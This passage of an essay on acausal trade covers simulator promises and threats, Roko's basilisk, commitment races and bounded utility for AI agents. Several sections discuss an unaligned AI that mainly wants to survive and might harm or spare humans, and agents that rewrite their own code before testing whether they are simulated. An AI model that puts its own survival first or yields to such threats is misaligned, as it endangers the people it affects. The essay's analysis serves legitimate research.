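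Capping an agent's rewards at 1 also bounds its utility, so a promise of 10^12 planets can't dominate its decisions just by being large. This protection is part of the set-up, not something the agent learns.

### Threats and Roko's basilisk

An agent that acts on promises or threats it can't test gives power to anyone who can describe one. The best-known example of such a threat is Roko's basilisk, named after a LessWrong user who suggested in 2010 that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic from the forum for several years.

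A future AI's threat to punish people who didn't help create it is weak. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change what they did, so an AI that reasons causally has no motive to do it. Any other AI would have a motive only if people had predicted its policy and acted on that prediction, and no human can predict a superintelligence in such detail. One can also just as easily imagine an AI that punishes those who did help.

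Critch has heard from several people that thinking about acausal trade harmed the mental health of people they know. He attributes this to others focusing too much on the worst possible deals when they present the subject. He doesn't believe acausal trade contains any powerful dangerous information that stands up to careful reasoning.

Threats between more capable agents are harder to dismiss. Suppose a simulator demands one planet and threatens to destroy H planets if it doesn't get it. Let t₁ be the probability that the agent faces such a threat if its policy is to pay, and t₀ the probability if its policy is to refuse. Paying costs t₁ planets on average. Refusing costs t₀ × H, assuming that the simulator always carries out its threat. So the agent should refuse if

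t₀ × H < t₁.

If H is 100 and t₁ is 50%, refusing is the better policy when t₀ is below 0.5%. t₀ is probably low, because destroying planets takes effort and gains the simulator nothing, so a simulator that predicts a refusal has no reason to make the threat. An agent that follows causal decision theory would like to have a policy of refusing, but once a threat exists, it gives up one planet to avoid losing 100.

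This argument for refusing threats has at least two difficulties. Some simulators might make threats anyway, because they are cruel or predict badly. If H is 10^12, then t₀ has to be below 5 × 10^-13 for refusal to be better, and the agent can't estimate a number that small. An agent with unbounded utility then faces Yudkowsky's original mugging again.

The agent also needs to tell threats from offers. Soares and Matolcsi disagreed about this distinction in the case of an AI that mainly wants to survive. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi sets out graded terms for such an AI. If it hands power to a successor that is loyal to humans, the simulators guarantee its survival. If it merely spares the humans, they give it a 50% chance, and if it harms them needlessly, at most 25%. Matolcsi compares these terms with never having existed, so even 25%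 is a gift, but an AI might compare them with being left alone, which would make the 25% a threat.

### The race to commit

Refusing works only if the other side knows about the refusal before it commits to the threat. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this can push agents to commit too early. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, the driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first wins.

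Across a causal boundary, which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent that studies its rivals before deciding may find that they have already committed, and then its best response is to give in. An agent that commits without studying its rivals can't be influenced by their commitments, so each agent has a reason to stop thinking early. As a group, they would do better if they all learned more before committing.

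Two well-meant commitments can also conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 planets, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their shares, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, which is about 67 planets for A and 33 for B. If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, each sees the other as a bully, and both are committed to fighting.

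Kokotajlo doesn't claim that this outcome is likely. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, takes the opposite view, arguing that the deadlines are not urgent and that agents simple enough to win such a race have no real power. Some of these agents, it says, are as stupid as rocks, and others were made by more intelligent beings, whom everyone else will deal with instead. This is a good answer to an agent that can't think at all but commits to demanding everything. It is less reassuring about a moderately intelligent agent that can already rewrite its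 own code but doesn't yet understand bargaining well.

### Agents that ignore simulators

An agent could avoid both threats and the pursuit of very unlikely gains by not responding to simulators. Armstrong's design rewards an agent only for the difference that being switched on makes, but this doesn't stop the agent from responding to simulators. A simulator simulates the switch as well as the agent, so it can see whether the agent was switched on and offer a reward that depends on that.

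Armstrong therefore suggests building the laws of physics into the agent's goal. For example, the agent might value human flourishing only in a universe that follows the known laws and will last for trillions of years. A simulation that met those conditions would be as good as a real universe. The drawback is that the agent would learn nothing from a miracle. If a god's voice came from every electron in the universe, the agent would attribute it to a quantum fluke.

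A milder version multiplies the value of each world by a number r, which is near 1 for ordinary worlds and much lower for miraculous or clearly simulated ones. If r applies to the worlds where someone is simulating the agent, the condition for accepting the planet offer becomes

s × r × V > 1 − s.

With s at 20% and V at 10, the agent refuses if r is below 0.4. With V at 10^12, it refuses only if r is below 4 × 10^-12. A large enough promised reward outweighs any fixed discount, and Armstrong recommends a bounded utility as well.

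He accepts that every version has a drawback. An agent that acts as if it were never in a simulation will make mistakes if it is in one. But simulators that understand its design have nothing to gain by threatening it.

### Whether to commit before thinking

Matolcsi and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris disagreed about early commitment in the comments on Matolcsi's post. Matolcsi wants people to commit now to rewarding merciful AIs later, because he doesn't trust his future self, who may decide after a million years of safety that ten planets are too much to give away. Shlegeris advised him to commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme when the time comes, and to carrying it out if it still seems good. Shlegeris considers acausal trade potentially dangerous and sees no need for a stronger promise.

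Dai doubted that later selves would feel bound by earlier commitments. He compared Matolcsi to a child yelling at his future self to spend any fortune he makes on comic books, and said the adult would ignore the child. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on action figures. He proposed a narrower commitment, to go ahead if no serious new downsides appear and the costs and benefits are still about what they seemed in 2024. Dai also said he no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, although he knows of no better one. If his future self follows it, he expects it will be because the theory seems right then, not because of an earlier promise.

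Matolcsi's scheme may not need a firm commitment. If the AI assigns probability h to the winners actually giving the reward, it accepts if h × w × T > 1 − w, where w is the winners' share of the measure and T is the total reward each of them would give. At h = 1/2, the winners have to offer twice as much as they would if the AI were certain of the reward. If the reward is a planet, they could easily double it. People who might one day run such simulations therefore lose little by waiting to commit.

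An agent that receives the offer is in a different position, because Matolcsi's winners reward only AIs that rewrite their code before testing whether they are in a simulation. Suppose V is 10 and the agent thinks s is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Accepting at once has an expected gain of about 1.8 planets. If the agent could first find out which value is correct, it would accept only if s were 50%, and its expected gain would be 2.25 planets. So it should investigate first if doing so has less than about a 20% chance of losing the offer.

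Now suppose V is 10^12 and s is equally likely to be 10^-15 or 10^-9. Accepting at once has an expected gain of about 499 planets, and investigating first raises this to 499.5. The agent should now investigate only if the chance of losing the offer is below 0.1%, because learning that s is tiny would save it only the one planet it would have given up, while waiting risks the whole expected reward. An agent that simply maximizes expected value is therefore least willing to investigate when its estimates are worst.

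Some ordinary agreements involve the same trade-off. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* considers deals over the wealth and influence that advanced AI could bring. People have to make these deals early or not at all, but if they make them early, they could commit to hugely important things before they are wise enough to judge those commitments.

### Building the competence to decide

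In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai proposes becoming better at philosophy before making any such decision. He fears mistakes such as miscalculating the value of influencing larger universes, failing to see how to value unfamiliar things in them, and overlooking the possibility of such influence altogether. He hopes for AIs that get better at philosophy as their other abilities grow, so that they can point out users' philosophical errors instead of just deferring to users.

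A civilisation can spend a long time thinking without losing much. Even if it stopped expanding for 1,000 years to think, it would lose only about one part in five million of the reachable universe, going by Ord's estimate of the loss from delay. It could also keep expanding and put off only the decision about simulators.

It is harder for an agent to know when to stop working on its philosophy, because it can't test whether that philosophy is good enough, just as it can't test a simulator's promise. It could check, for example, whether independent lines of reasoning reach the same answer, but they might share a mistake.

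### Norms that many civilisations would endorse

Critch thinks an agent should focus on doing what a great many civilisations would value, rather than on bargaining with one imagined partner. It can expect more from this, since all of those civilisations might reward it at once. It can also ask which general norms they would uphold. He compares asking this to what moral philosophers have long done, and thinks the answers will often look like ordinary decency.

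His main examples are norms about respecting boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Under these norms, people shouldn't enter somebody's home without consent, and aliens shouldn't visit Earth without ours. Boundaries exist whatever anyone thinks of them, which means many different minds would notice them and expect others to notice them too. Respecting them is therefore a natural point of agreement for civilisations that can't talk to each other.

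As with the programs that prove facts about one another, Critch uses a result in logic, here Payor's lemma, to show how civilisations could agree on a norm without an infinite regress in which each waits to see what the others conclude. Let x be the statement that civilisations of a certain kind uphold the norm. The lemma applies if they uphold it whenever they can prove "if x is provable, x is true".

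1. Assume that x is provable. Then "if x is provable, x is true" is provable as well, because its conclusion is.
2. The civilisations therefore uphold the norm, so x is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together prove that if x is provable, x is true. This is the very proof that the civilisations were looking for, so they uphold the norm.

The proof shows that the civilisations can agree on a norm without a regress, but it works for any norm they are willing to uphold on this condition, including a cruel one. The case for boundaries therefore has to depend on how easily different minds would recognise and accept them.

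Dai asked why civilisations wouldn't instead merge all their goals into a single utility function. Critch replied that they would first need rules for merging and for dealing with a party that had exaggerated its preferences, and he regards those as questions about boundaries. Dai also suggested that many civilisations may have lost control to unaligned AIs, which would make it harder to guess what the majority wants. Critch doesn't expect AIs to discover these norms and obey them automatically.

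A civilisation that follows such norms wouldn't normally give up a planet just because one unusual simulator might want it to. It might still gain from others that favour the same norms, if their behaviour depends on how it behaves.

### What each policy costs

| Policy | If rewarding simulators exist | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | The agent may earn the reward, but it could get bad terms or invite threats | It loses whatever it gives up and can't change its mind |
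| Decline to commit and think later | It loses rewards meant only for those who act early | It loses very little |
| Build competence first | It loses the same early rewards, but makes fewer mistakes with later ones | It spends resources on philosophy, which is useful anyway |
| Follow widely endorsed norms | It misses rewards for unusual acts, such as giving up a planet | It bears the cost of the norms, most of which it might want to follow anyway |
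| Ignore simulators | It loses every reward, but gives nobody a reason to threaten it | It loses nothing |

An agent can combine most of these options. It could follow common norms while it builds up its competence, and put off any stranger deal until later. But committing now rules out the other options. The best reason to commit now would be evidence that many simulators reward only those who act before they can tell whether they are in a simulation. So far, the only evidence is that a few people, including Matolcsi, say they would like to run such simulations.
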